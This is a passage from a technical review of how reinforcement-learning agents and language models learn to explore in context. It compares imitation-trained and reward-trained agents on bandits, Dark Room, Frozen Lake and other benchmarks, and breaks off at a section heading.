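$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\right] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

To check this, Chen and colleagues generated 5,000 continuations from the same starting context. Generating these imagined rounds requires predicting rewards, which DPT does not do, so they trained two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward. GDPT is trained on recordings of Thompson sampling to predict the next pull and its reward, which makes it similar to AD.

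DPT and both variants failed every test of sufficient-statistic invariance. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. A network built to ignore the order of the pulls passed the sorting test automatically but failed the others.

These failures are very consistent but may be small, because with 5,000 contexts the test can detect a change of 0.001 in a probability if the change nearly always goes the same way. The altered contexts were also unlike those in training. In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, for example, the replacement noise had about twice the standard deviation of the original rewards. This would not affect a true posterior sampler, but it could affect a network that had only learned to approximate one on ordinary contexts.

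The martingale test is also questionable for DPT′, because even an ideal version of DPT′ can fail it. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, and arm B is equally likely to always give 1 or always give 0. With no data, DPT′ picks each arm half the time. If it picks B in an imagined round, it predicts a reward of 1, because B is the best arm only if it gives 1, and from then on it always picks B. If it picks A, the reward gives no information about B, so it still picks B half the time. The average probability of picking B therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after one imagined round. GDPT doesn't have this problem, because it learns to predict the reward of whichever arm comes next, so its failures on the test are better evidence.

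GDPT nevertheless had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. A model can choose arms with the wrong probabilities and lose very little reward. If the two best arms average 0.70 and 0.69, moving 20 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes the expected reward by 0.002 per round. Low regret therefore does not show which method a network uses, and neither does a direct walk to the goal in Dark Room.

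The same caution applies to the large DPT model Vintix II. Polubarov and colleagues gave it between zero and 500 steps of expert data and found that its range of actions narrowed steadily as the data increased. This is consistent with posterior sampling, as they say, but any learner that becomes more certain with more data would show the same pattern.

### Noisier rewards and added curiosity

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, then tested it at other noise levels. They report that DPT can handle reward distributions it did not see in training.

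This should have a limit, because an ideal DPT trained on one noise level treats all rewards as if they had that level of noise. After ten pulls of an arm, it would treat the average reward as accurate to within about 0.09. If the true standard deviation is 0.9, the average is accurate only to within about 0.28, so the model stops trying arms too early.

Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, found that DPT's regret rose steeply as rewards became noisier, and tried to reduce the problem by adding a bonus for exploration to its training. A second network predicts the average reward of every arm. DPT receives these predictions as an extra input and trains on

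$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid D) - \lambda \sum_a \left(\hat\mu_a - \mu_a\right)^2 \pi_\theta(a \mid D)$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the predicted and $\mu_a$ the true average reward of arm $a$. The loss is lower if the model gives more probability to arms whose rewards are hard to predict.

The effect on the ideal solution can be large. Suppose that, given the evidence, arm A has an 80% chance of being best and arm B has 20%, and that the predictor has no error on A but is typically off by 0.05 on B. With $\lambda = 200$, one of the settings that Yang and Chen used, the ideal probability of choosing B rises from 20% to about 31%. As with UCB, the model tries uncertain arms more often than their chance of being best.

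This slowed the rise in regret, particularly when the training recordings were long and mostly showed an expert's choices. The advantage faded as the noise increased further, and very large values of $\lambda$ made training unstable. The method also needs the true average rewards during training, although Yang and Chen found that averages from the recordings may do almost as well. They present the method as a way to reduce the harm from biased data, not as a full solution to exploration.

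### Hundreds of tasks in ten domains

Vintix II is the largest test so far of how well DPT generalizes to new tasks. Polubarov and colleagues trained the model on ten domains and held 46 tasks from those domains out of training. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, the model reached 102% of the demonstrator's performance in driving, 100% in a set of classical control problems, and 92% and 78% in two building-energy domains.

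In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well starting with an empty context as it did with demonstrations. The unseen tasks in these domains probably resemble the training tasks so closely that there is little to find out, though the model could instead be exploring very efficiently. On training tasks in four domains, its performance was already close to the demonstrator's in the first episode.

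The two exceptions were robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tasks for a pair of robotic hands, where the model did clearly worse without demonstrations. Some researchers consider the Meta-World test unrealistic without extra information about the task. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models use information well but are still limited at exploring for it. The model also needs separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions, so it cannot transfer to an entirely new domain.

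### New teammates

A learner may also face an unfamiliar partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a cooking game where two agents prepare and deliver dishes together, each seeing only a small area around itself. The learners trained on recordings of play with 80 teammates per kitchen, and all of these teammates had learned the game through reinforcement learning. The learners then played with teammates that followed hand-written rules. The partner's behaviour stayed fixed, so the learner could in principle work it out over 100 episodes.

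| Agent | New teammates | New teammates and kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| AD | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| DPT | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Trained on reward from recordings | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Overall, the imitators' average returns were no better than a random agent's, and they hardly improved from one episode to the next. In one kitchen the imitators got in their partners' way, so AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random actions earned 0. Longer contexts and larger models helped only a little.

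These averages partly reflect how the test works. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable teammate could do almost everything alone, and AD, DPT and the random agent all earned between 35 and 40 when paired with it. With the two least cooperative teammates in the same kitchens, AD and DPT earned nothing. The clearest evidence against learning in context therefore comes from the other two kitchens, where scores varied more but did not improve.

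The agent trained on reward was an adapted version of AMAGO, the predecessor of AMAGO-2. It learned from the same recordings and did no better, so imitation cannot be the only cause of the failure. The number of teammates may partly explain it, since AD needed far more than 80 training tasks to learn well in Key-to-Door.

### Tasks that change midway

In all these tests, the task stays the same while the agent learns it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) points out that success on new tasks does not show whether an agent can recover when its current task changes. After a change, old evidence may be misleading, but it may become useful again if the earlier conditions return. The bandit with switched arms does not test this kind of recovery, because its good arms never changed within a task.

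An ideal DPT would probably be slow to recover when rewards change. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.8 over 100 pulls and then starts averaging 0.2, while arm B is known to average 0.5. A learner that weights all pulls equally needs another 101 pulls of A before A's overall average falls below 0.5. If its context holds only the last 50 pulls, it needs 26. Vintix II trains on shuffled contexts without information about position, so it can favor recent evidence only by dropping the oldest steps. AD receives its history in order, but the learning histories it copies contain no changes of task, so it has no examples of recovery to imitate.

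When Zhang and colleagues trained CV-ICRL with a context of 200 steps instead of 400, its average return in one type of walled room fell from 0.95 to 0.04. A learner that can handle change has to take the order of its evidence into account, whereas a posterior sampler for a fixed task should ignore it. This difference also affects how to interpret the tests of Chen and colleagues.

### Why the studies disagree about AD and DPT

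Polubarov and colleagues found that DPT generalised better than their earlier AD-based model, while Zhang and colleagues found that AD performed much better than DPT. The two studies used such different data, labels and action spaces that both results can be right.

Vintix II had more data than its AD-based predecessor, and its recordings came from demonstrators whose actions became less noisy over time, so the contexts included both good and bad behaviour. Polubarov and colleagues could also label every recorded situation with the demonstrator's action, and a robot's sensors often provide most of the information it needs to choose a good action. In MiniGrid, AD trained on PPO's learning histories, the kind of data it was designed for.

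MiniGrid also hides most of the room, so the right action can depend on what the agent saw a few steps earlier. AD receives those steps in order and can use them as memory. The original DPT receives only its current view and finished episodes, so it may keep making the same mistake. This might explain why DPT succeeded in 75% of one type of lava room but only 5% of the matching rooms with walls. Stepping into lava ends the episode at once, and the episode is then added to the context, whereas an agent stuck behind a wall can wander until time runs out.

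The action spaces also matter. A robot's actions are continuous, and if it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a model that outputs a single bell curve may steer it toward the middle. Polubarov and colleagues suspect that this held back earlier versions of DPT, so they gave Vintix II an output layer that can represent several separate good actions. This layer may explain part of Vintix II's lead. In MiniGrid, however, the agent chooses from seven separate actions, and an ordinary output layer can already give high probability to both "left" and "right".

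## When training on returns produces exploration and when it suppresses it

An imitator's exploration depends on what its training data contain. An agent trained on return learns to explore only if exploring earns it more reward while it is still learning. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested when this happens without any added bonus for curiosity. They define exploration as choosing actions with the aim of gaining information, and they proposed three conditions for it to emerge:

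1. **Recurring tasks.** The agent meets the same task several times, so early discoveries stay useful.
2. **Memory.** The agent can use what happened in earlier episodes.
3. **Long-horizon credit.** Training credits an action with rewards that come in later episodes.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with DQN. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. They call the training objective "greedy" because it includes only reward.

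The experiments used two environments, a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake. Each arm of the bandit pays out with a fixed probability, and an episode was a single pull. Frozen Lake is a small grid with holes, where reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. After each episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so a task lasted $n$ episodes on average. In the standard set-up, $n$ was 30, the context held 1,024 tokens (the units of a language model's input), and a reward one episode later counted for 90% as much.

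Scores run from 0, the average for a random agent, to 1, the performance of an agent that knows the task. The first table shows scores for tasks of different lengths.

| Mean episodes per task | Trained agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

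The second varies the length of the context.

| Context in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The agent beat Thompson sampling when it had long tasks and enough memory. Rentschler and Roberts expected this, because Thompson sampling is designed for long runs and can be improved on in short ones. Frozen Lake needs a longer context than the bandit because each episode takes many steps.

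They conclude that exploration collapses without recurring tasks or memory. The scores support only the weaker conclusion that experience stops being useful. If a task lasts for one pull, no agent can beat random choice. Thompson sampling also scores about zero in that case, although its rule for exploring has not changed. An agent that forgets its results would score zero even if it kept trying every arm.

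The only direct record of exploration comes from ten runs on one Frozen Lake grid. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the square below it, and about 9% in holes. From the eighth episode on, it almost never entered a hole and sometimes reached the goal. Rentschler and Roberts describe this as a search that spreads outwards from the start. But they also report that in some runs the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

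### Exploration without credit for later episodes

Rentschler and Roberts removed the third condition by giving rewards in later episodes no weight. In the bandit, the value of a pull is then just the reward expected from that pull, so nothing in the objective favours learning about an arm. Surprisingly, the agent still explored and did about as well as before. In Frozen Lake, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which was still well above a random agent's.

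Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained this way should learn the average reward of each arm, and always choosing the arm with the highest average is not Thompson sampling. They suggest that the transformer's estimates also vary with accidental details of its context, and that this variation works like drawing from the range of plausible rewards. As evidence, they ran the same bandit many times, starting each run with a different random context. The agent's choices varied widely between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They say that the mechanism has no theoretical proof.

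An agent with accurate averages and no such randomness might behave in much the same way. Suppose each arm's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An untried arm has an expected reward of 1/2. One failed pull lowers the estimate to 1/3, so the agent moves to another arm, while one success raises it to 2/3, so the agent stays. At the start all the arms have the same expected reward, so tiny errors in the agent's estimates determine which one it picks, and these errors could differ from one context to the next. The choices would therefore vary at first and agree later, as they did in the experiment.

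In Frozen Lake, the agent without credit for later episodes still received credit for rewards later in the same episode, so it had a reason to look for the goal. Anything it found stayed in its context for the next episode, which could account for much of its score of 0.408. The gap between 0.408 and 0.670 is the best evidence in the study that an agent learns something more from credit across episodes.

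Giving later attempts more credit does not always help. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model to make up to three attempts at each task and varied how much the later attempts counted. Counting each further attempt at 60% of the one before worked best in a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated online shop, while about 90% helped in Minesweeper.

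The training data also limit what we can conclude from the bandit result. Rentschler and Roberts trained only on recordings of random actions, so the data already included every arm, and the network never trained on the results of its own choices. They also filled its context with random actions before each test. Their agent therefore belongs with the value learners of Tarasov and colleagues rather than with RL².

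So an agent can learn from reward to search well without learning to value information. A better test would include an action that never earns reward itself but shows where reward is, like reading the sign in the earlier example of ten doors. Neither the bandit nor Frozen Lake has such an action. If the agent gets no credit for reward in later episodes, the correct value of reading the sign is zero, and neither pseudo-Thompson sampling nor accurate averages would lead the agent to choose it over a door that might have a reward. An agent that gets credit for later episodes could learn to read the sign.

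### How early losses teach an agent not to explore

Return training can also teach an agent to avoid exploring, even when exploring would increase its return. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, showed this with a ten-armed bandit that lasts 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical one is therefore worse than the first arm, but the best of the nine averages about 1.5. A good agent would give up the certain 0.5 for a few pulls to find the best arm, then stay with it.

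Norman and Clune explain why RL² fails to learn this:

1. The network starts with random weights, so when it happens to find a good arm, it does not reliably go back to it.
2. Pulling an unknown arm therefore costs 0.5 on average and brings little benefit later.
3. Training responds to the lower return by making such pulls less likely.
4. The agent then gets hardly any practice at using discoveries, so exploration never begins to pay.

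A simplified version shows how reliable the agent has to be. Suppose it tries one unknown arm and afterwards chooses between that arm and the safe one, picking the better of the two with probability $q$. Leaving out noise in the rewards, each later pull changes its expected reward, compared with always pulling the safe arm, by

$$0.198\,q - 0.698\,(1-q)$$

The first number is the average gain from choosing the better arm, and the second is the average loss from choosing the worse one. An agent that chooses at random loses 0.25 per pull. Even an agent that is right 70% of the time would get a higher return by never trying the unknown arm. Exploring increases the return only when $q$ exceeds about 0.78, and an untrained network's $q$ is far lower.

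The table shows the total reward over 100 pulls. In the second version, the first arm always gives 0, so trying another arm loses no reward on average.

| Agent | Safe arm gives 0.5 | Safe arm gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

In four of five training runs with the better safe arm, RL² learned to pull only that arm and earned exactly 50. Raising the safe arm's reward cut RL²'s average reward by more than half, although every strategy earns at least as much with the better safe arm as with the worse one. An ideal return-maximiser would explore in both versions, so the failure comes from how the agent learns, not from the objective.

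This setup meets all three of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions: rewards recur, the agent has memory, and training uses the total over all 100 pulls. The conditions therefore do not guarantee exploration, and Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that other obstacles may exist. Their own bandit had no safe arm, so an unfamiliar arm was no worse on average than any other. Training on random recordings may also protect against this failure, because the recordings keep including every arm even if the current network would explore little.

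### When a curiosity bonus and longer training do not help

The same thing happened in Dark Treasure Rooms, a version of Dark Room with eight hidden objects. The agent has ten episodes of nine steps each. An object's value lies anywhere between $\rho$ and 2, with $\rho = -4$ in the hard version, so only a third of the objects are worth finding. If the agent visits an unknown object and then returns to it $n$ times if its value was positive, the expected total is

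$$\frac{\rho+2}{2} + n\,\frac{2}{2-\rho}$$

For $\rho = -4$ this equals $-1 + n/3$, so exploring is worthwhile only if the agent makes more than three return visits. RL² rarely moved and earned 0.2, while First-Explore earned 2.0. When no object had a negative value, RL² earned 7.2 and First-Explore 11.1. In a milder version, where more than one return visit was enough, RL² still earned only 0.4, while First-Explore earned 4.4.

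Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, which adds a bonus for visiting new situations and gradually removes it during training. HyperX moved around more than RL² but did not learn to use what it found. Once the bonus had faded, it mostly stayed still, like RL². Training it for ten times as long gave the same result. The bonus temporarily made exploring worthwhile, but the task reward still discouraged exploration.

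### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

First-Explore avoids the problem by training two policies, which share most of one transformer:

1. The explore policy plays an episode, which goes into the context.
2. The exploit policy uses this context to play an episode of its own, which does not stay in the context.
3. If the exploit episode earns at least as much as the best one so far, training makes its actions more likely. If it earns more than the best so far, training also makes the preceding exploratory actions more likely.
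4. After training, Norman and Clune test how many episodes the agent should explore before it switches to exploiting for good.

Because the reward lost while exploring does not count against the explore policy, poor exploitation early in training no longer teaches the agent to stay with the safe option. In the bandit, the trained agent explored for about ten pulls and then switched abruptly to nearly optimal ones. In a harder test, a maze with traps and treasures that look alike from a distance, it earned 0.47, where the best possible average was at most 0.64, while RL² learned to turn on the spot and earned nothing.

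Both of First-Explore's policies learn by imitating their own most successful episodes, so their exploration is return-trained in the same sense as AMAGO-2's. First-Explore also did better than RL² when exploring did not require giving up reward, so separating the policies probably does not explain its whole lead. RL²'s own score drops when the safe arm improves, which is stronger evidence than this lead for the failure that Norman and Clune describe.

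The separation has two drawbacks. The explore policy gets credit only for the next exploit episode, so it does not learn to make discoveries that would only help it explore better later. It is also not trained to avoid negative rewards while exploring. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot cook that endangers people or damages the kitchen while trying out a new recipe.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers a similar option for language models that search for information. Selected exploration episodes get zero reward in training, so the model learns only from the rewards in exploitation episodes.

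### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Return-trained exploration can work across a very large range of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind describe the Adaptive Agent, which extends the RL² approach to a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Many of the tasks have hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a new object. The agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine, and some wrong combinations lead to a dead end.

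The agent trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six episodes per task. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, the agent did better with more episodes in over 80% of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

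Scale was only part of the reason. A plain recurrent network of the same total size did not learn to adapt, and agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than those trained with a curriculum. A transformer with 265 million parameters did poorly when trained from scratch, but did well when it also imitated a smaller agent early in training. The smaller agent had learned from reward. During this early phase, the large agent chose its own actions, and the smaller one supplied the target probabilities for them. The large agent's exploration therefore came partly from imitation, though no person had designed the behaviour it imitated.

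Norman and Clune suspect that the Adaptive Agent would struggle where exploring means giving up reward, though they did not test it. Their suspicion is plausible because the agent's world gives reward only while the agent meets the goal. Until it finds a solution, a failed experiment takes time but forfeits no reward that it could otherwise count on. The agent's success therefore does not show that scale alone would solve the bandit with a safe arm.

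When it was trained on at most six episodes per task, it stopped improving after 13 episodes. Training on up to 24 episodes, with a longer memory, let it keep improving for much longer. It also failed at a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training world.

### New task families and new rewards

Recent work gives mixed evidence on whether such agents can handle a new kind of task. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with PPO over several episodes of each task. On Meta-World's simulated robot tasks, the agent succeeded in more than 50% of tests on task families it had not been trained on, far more often than RL².

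However, the agent could see the goal position in these tests, so it mainly had to recognise the kind of task. METTA also keeps part of its memory in a small network whose weights change as the agent acts, so it is not strictly in-context reinforcement learning. Switching off these weight changes made little difference on one of the Meta-World benchmarks but greatly reduced success in a maze with a hidden goal.

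The maze is more informative about exploration. METTA visited 45% of it on average, compared with 33% and 25% for two earlier transformer agents, one of which visited exactly the same parts in every episode. All three learned from reward, so training on return does not by itself produce a systematic search.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of generality by changing what earns reward. A standard return-trained agent learned to control 10,000 variations of a simulated walking body, always with a reward for walking forwards. It coped well with new bodies, but did not adjust its behaviour to earn more when the reward was for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch.

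Their own method, MetaBFM, combines return training with learning a wide range of behaviours without reward. In a new task, it can use the rewards it receives to estimate which situations are valuable and choose a behaviour to match. This worked for the new walking rewards, and the agent kept improving for many more episodes than it had trained on. In a mode that worked like an ordinary return-trained agent, MetaBFM largely repeated its first attempt at Meta-World tasks. Its success rate was also about the same as chance when the researchers added a new reward for reaching a hidden target.

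MetaBFM failed on Meta-World's five held-out task families in both modes, whereas METTA often succeeded on new families. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark and different training data, so comparing them does not show how far return-trained agents can generalise to new families. The walking experiment is easier to interpret, because the agent could control new bodies and failed only when the reward changed. It had trained on a single reward function, so it had never needed to find out what was being rewarded.

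## Language models taught to explore by imitation and by reward

Most of the agents described so far learned to explore starting from random weights, but a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on bandit problems. That text probably includes explanations of UCB, and the model can write out its reasoning before it chooses. Researchers have tried to improve how these models explore using imitation, reward and mixtures of the two. The effect of this training depends partly on how the model behaved beforehand.

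### Language models without special training

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 50-round bandits. In each round, the model received a text record of its past choices and rewards and replied with its next choice. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models 65%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models tried hardly any new arms after about ten rounds. When they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, all three sizes tried only a quarter of the ten arms.

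The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its history. When Schmied and colleagues gave it random histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly, it chose that arm 96% of the time, even if the arm had given low rewards. The largest model chose the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, but it strongly favoured the arm with the best rewards so far.

A third test compared the largest model's calculations with its choices. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate a value for each arm and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right arm nearly nine times in ten. When they did, it chose that arm only 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. These choices can differ only when the calculation favours an untried arm, so the model was avoiding new arms even after working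 out that it should try one.

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) found little learning in an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model chose the best arm in 9.3% of its first 100 pulls and 10.7% of its first 1,000, while UCB's rate rose from 33% to 65%.

Models do better when an external procedure organises their exploration. When Schmied and colleagues made their models try every arm once at the start, performance improved greatly. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), who used a language model's answers to implement posterior sampling explicitly. This can work much better than prompting the model and relying on it to explore on its own.

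### Four ways to train the same model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, made the most direct comparison of imitation and reward in language models. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits. At each round, the model received the number of pulls and average reward for each arm, wrote out its reasoning, and picked an arm. Training episodes lasted 50 rounds and test episodes lasted 300.

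There were two kinds of training task. In the Gaussian tasks, rewards vary around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages themselves come from a normal distribution with mean 0. In the Bernoulli tasks, each arm pays either 0 or 1, with a probability drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For each kind of task, Chen and colleagues trained four agents:

- **Worked examples.** The model learns to reproduce about 32,000 written UCB calculations, each ending with UCB's choice. The situations come from UCB's own runs.
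- **Raw reward.** The model plays the bandit itself, and PPO adjusts its weights to raise the sum of rewards, with each round counting 5% less than the one before.
- **Regret-based reward.** The training is the same, but a score based on the true averages replaces the noisy reward.
- **Agreement with UCB.** The model plays the bandit itself and gets a reward of 1 whenever it makes the choice that UCB would make from the same record, and 0 otherwise. Later rounds do not count towards the value of a choice.

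The regret-based score for pulling arm $a$ is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_{\min}}{\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{\min}}$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the average of the worst arm. The score is 1 for the best arm and 0 for the worst, so luck plays no part in it. Chen and colleagues say that this leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. That is true if the agent knows which task it faces. But the division makes a task with nearly equal arms count as much as one with large differences, so the best policy for an unknown task could change slightly.

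Only the agents with raw and regret-based rewards are return-trained. Training on the worked examples is close to AD, because the model learns to predict recorded actions in another agent's histories. The UCB-matching agent is trained with reinforcement learning, but it is rewarded for imitating UCB. Its training belongs with the mixed training of Wang and colleagues, in which the learner produces its own histories and a teacher supplies the right answers.

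The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on Gaussian tasks like those in training. An agent counts as having abandoned the best arm if it never chooses that arm again before round 300.

| Agent | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Abandoned by round 50 | Abandoned by round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
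| Raw reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Agreement with UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

All four kinds of training worked well. There was little left to gain, since the best of five such arms averages about 1.16. But Chen and colleagues warn that the trained agents give up on the best arm more often than the untrained model and the standard algorithms do.

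This warning rests on only 64 test episodes, so 1.6% is a single episode. By round 50, the UCB-matching agent had abandoned the best arm in five episodes, UCB in two and the raw-reward agent in one. The warning therefore fits the two imitators better than the agent trained on raw reward, which did no worse than UCB at either point.

The untrained model's score of zero is also not evidence of skilful exploration. In the first 50 rounds, it chose the arm with the best average so far only 49% of the time. An agent that picks arms at random would almost never abandon an arm either.

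### Training on reward from two different starting points

The smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, started out with the opposite tendency. Before training, it chose the arm with the best average so far 86% of the time in the first 50 rounds. Both kinds of task reward made it less greedy but made the larger model greedier.

| Agent | Greedy choices, 3 billion | Greedy choices, 7 billion |
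|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 85.9% | 48.7% |
| Raw reward | 81.0% | 78.3% |
| Regret-based reward | 77.7% | 83.7% |

UCB made the greedy choice 83% of the time over these rounds. Training on reward thus moved both models to roughly the same rate as a good algorithm, one from above and the other from below. It also made the small model less likely to abandon the best arm. By round 150, the untrained model had done so in 12.5% of episodes, the raw-reward agent in 7.8% and the regret-reward agent in 1.6%. The general claim that training makes language models exploit too early therefore doesn't hold for the small model trained on task reward.

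However, the small model gained much less reward this way. Its average rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with raw reward and to 0.75 with the regret-based version. Training it to agree with UCB raised the average to 0.95, and training it on worked examples raised it to 1.04. Chen and colleagues think a small model struggles to connect an exploratory pull with the rewards it makes possible many rounds later. A teacher avoids this problem by marking every choice as right or wrong.

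Schmied and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2. Training the 2-billion-parameter model on reward lowered its regret and raised the share of arms it tried by about 12 percentage points. This share fell during the first 10,000 updates and rose later, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training reduced exploration. The model also copied less often. When one arm had appeared up to ten times in a row, the model chose the most frequent arm in 35% of cases, down from 70% before training, though copying stayed common after many repetitions.

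The trained model still explored less than it should. Adding a reward of 1 for each new arm it tried raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's. This exploration is return-trained, but the designers rewarded it directly, so the model did not discover it as a means to other rewards. Imitation was again easier. A model fine-tuned on 32,000 UCB runs had about the same regret as UCB, whether or not the training data included written reasoning.

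### New kinds of bandit

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers to new kinds of bandit more reliably than fine-tuning on worked examples, but their best evidence comes from an agent rewarded for matching UCB. Agents trained on raw or regret-based reward transferred less well between Gaussian and Bernoulli tasks, and their worst results varied more. The result therefore mainly compares two ways of imitating UCB and gives little reason to think that training on return generalises better than imitation.

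Fine-tuning sometimes succeeded. The model trained on Gaussian examples agreed closely with UCB in every environment tested. At 3 billion parameters, the fine-tuned agent had the lowest regret of all the trained agents in almost every environment.

It failed when it had trained on Bernoulli tasks and then met negative rewards. Bernoulli rewards are 0 or 1, so no arm in the worked examples ever had a negative average. Suppose that an arm has averaged −0.40 over four pulls by round 20. The UCB version that Chen and colleagues used adds a bonus of

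$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{4}} \approx 0.43$$

so the arm's value is 0.03. The fine-tuned model often got such sums wrong. It then tended to disregard its own results as well. In one set of Gaussian tasks, it picked an arm other than the one to which it had given the highest value 78% of the time. This rose to 89% when the researchers lowered the average reward by 1, and fell to 44% when they raised it by 1.

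Adding the same number to every reward does not change UCB's choices. The model had learned to write out the calculation in a form that worked for the numbers in its training, and lost some of its ability to do basic arithmetic with other numbers. This is a failure of imitation, but it is little evidence about AD in general, because an AD transformer that predicts actions directly does not write out any arithmetic.

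The UCB-matching agent handled the same change better. It trained on its own histories with no prescribed method of reasoning, so it could learn a calculation that it was able to carry out. The worked-examples agent differed in both respects, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

Agents trained on raw reward did slightly better in test environments where the arms had similar average rewards and the rewards were very noisy, which makes the best arm harder to find. The other agents did poorly there because they settled on an arm too soon.

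### How an imitator became greedier than UCB

The UCB-matching agent earned slightly more than its teacher. In the Gaussian tasks, its written reasoning almost always referred to a formula that looks like UCB but has a different bonus:

$$\text{UCB:}\quad \hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_a}} \qquad\qquad \text{agent:}\quad \hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (n_a+1)}{n_a}}$$

Here $t$ is the current round and $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled arm $a$. In UCB, an arm's bonus keeps growing while the arm isn't pulled, so UCB eventually tries it again. In the agent's version, the bonus changes only when the agent pulls that arm. With $C = 0.5$ and an arm pulled twice, UCB's bonus grows from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, while the agent's stays at 0.37. If the best arm falls far enough behind after two unlucky pulls, the agent never pulls it again.

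Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that UCB mostly chooses greedily once it has some experience. An agent that always picked the option with the best average reward so far would match 83% of UCB's choices in the first 50 rounds and collect 83% of the possible reward, without learning anything about uncertainty. When the trained agent departed from its own formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

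The other explanation is poor arithmetic. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct formula but made mistakes with the logarithms and square roots. The wrong answers earned no reward, and training seems to have discouraged the formula along with the mistakes.

The new formula may be reasonable for a short run. UCB's growing bonus is useful when a run has no fixed end, but an agent with 50 rounds has less reason to return to an arm that looked poor. In the Bernoulli tasks the agent came to use $\hat\mu_a + C/\sqrt{n_a}$, the same type of rule that Lee and colleagues had used as their UCB benchmark for DPT. But the results become more uneven, with the agent choosing the best arm nearly all the time in most episodes and hardly at all in a few. An average over episodes hides this, so Chen and colleagues recommend measuring abandonment as well as regret.

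### Copying UCB on larger problems

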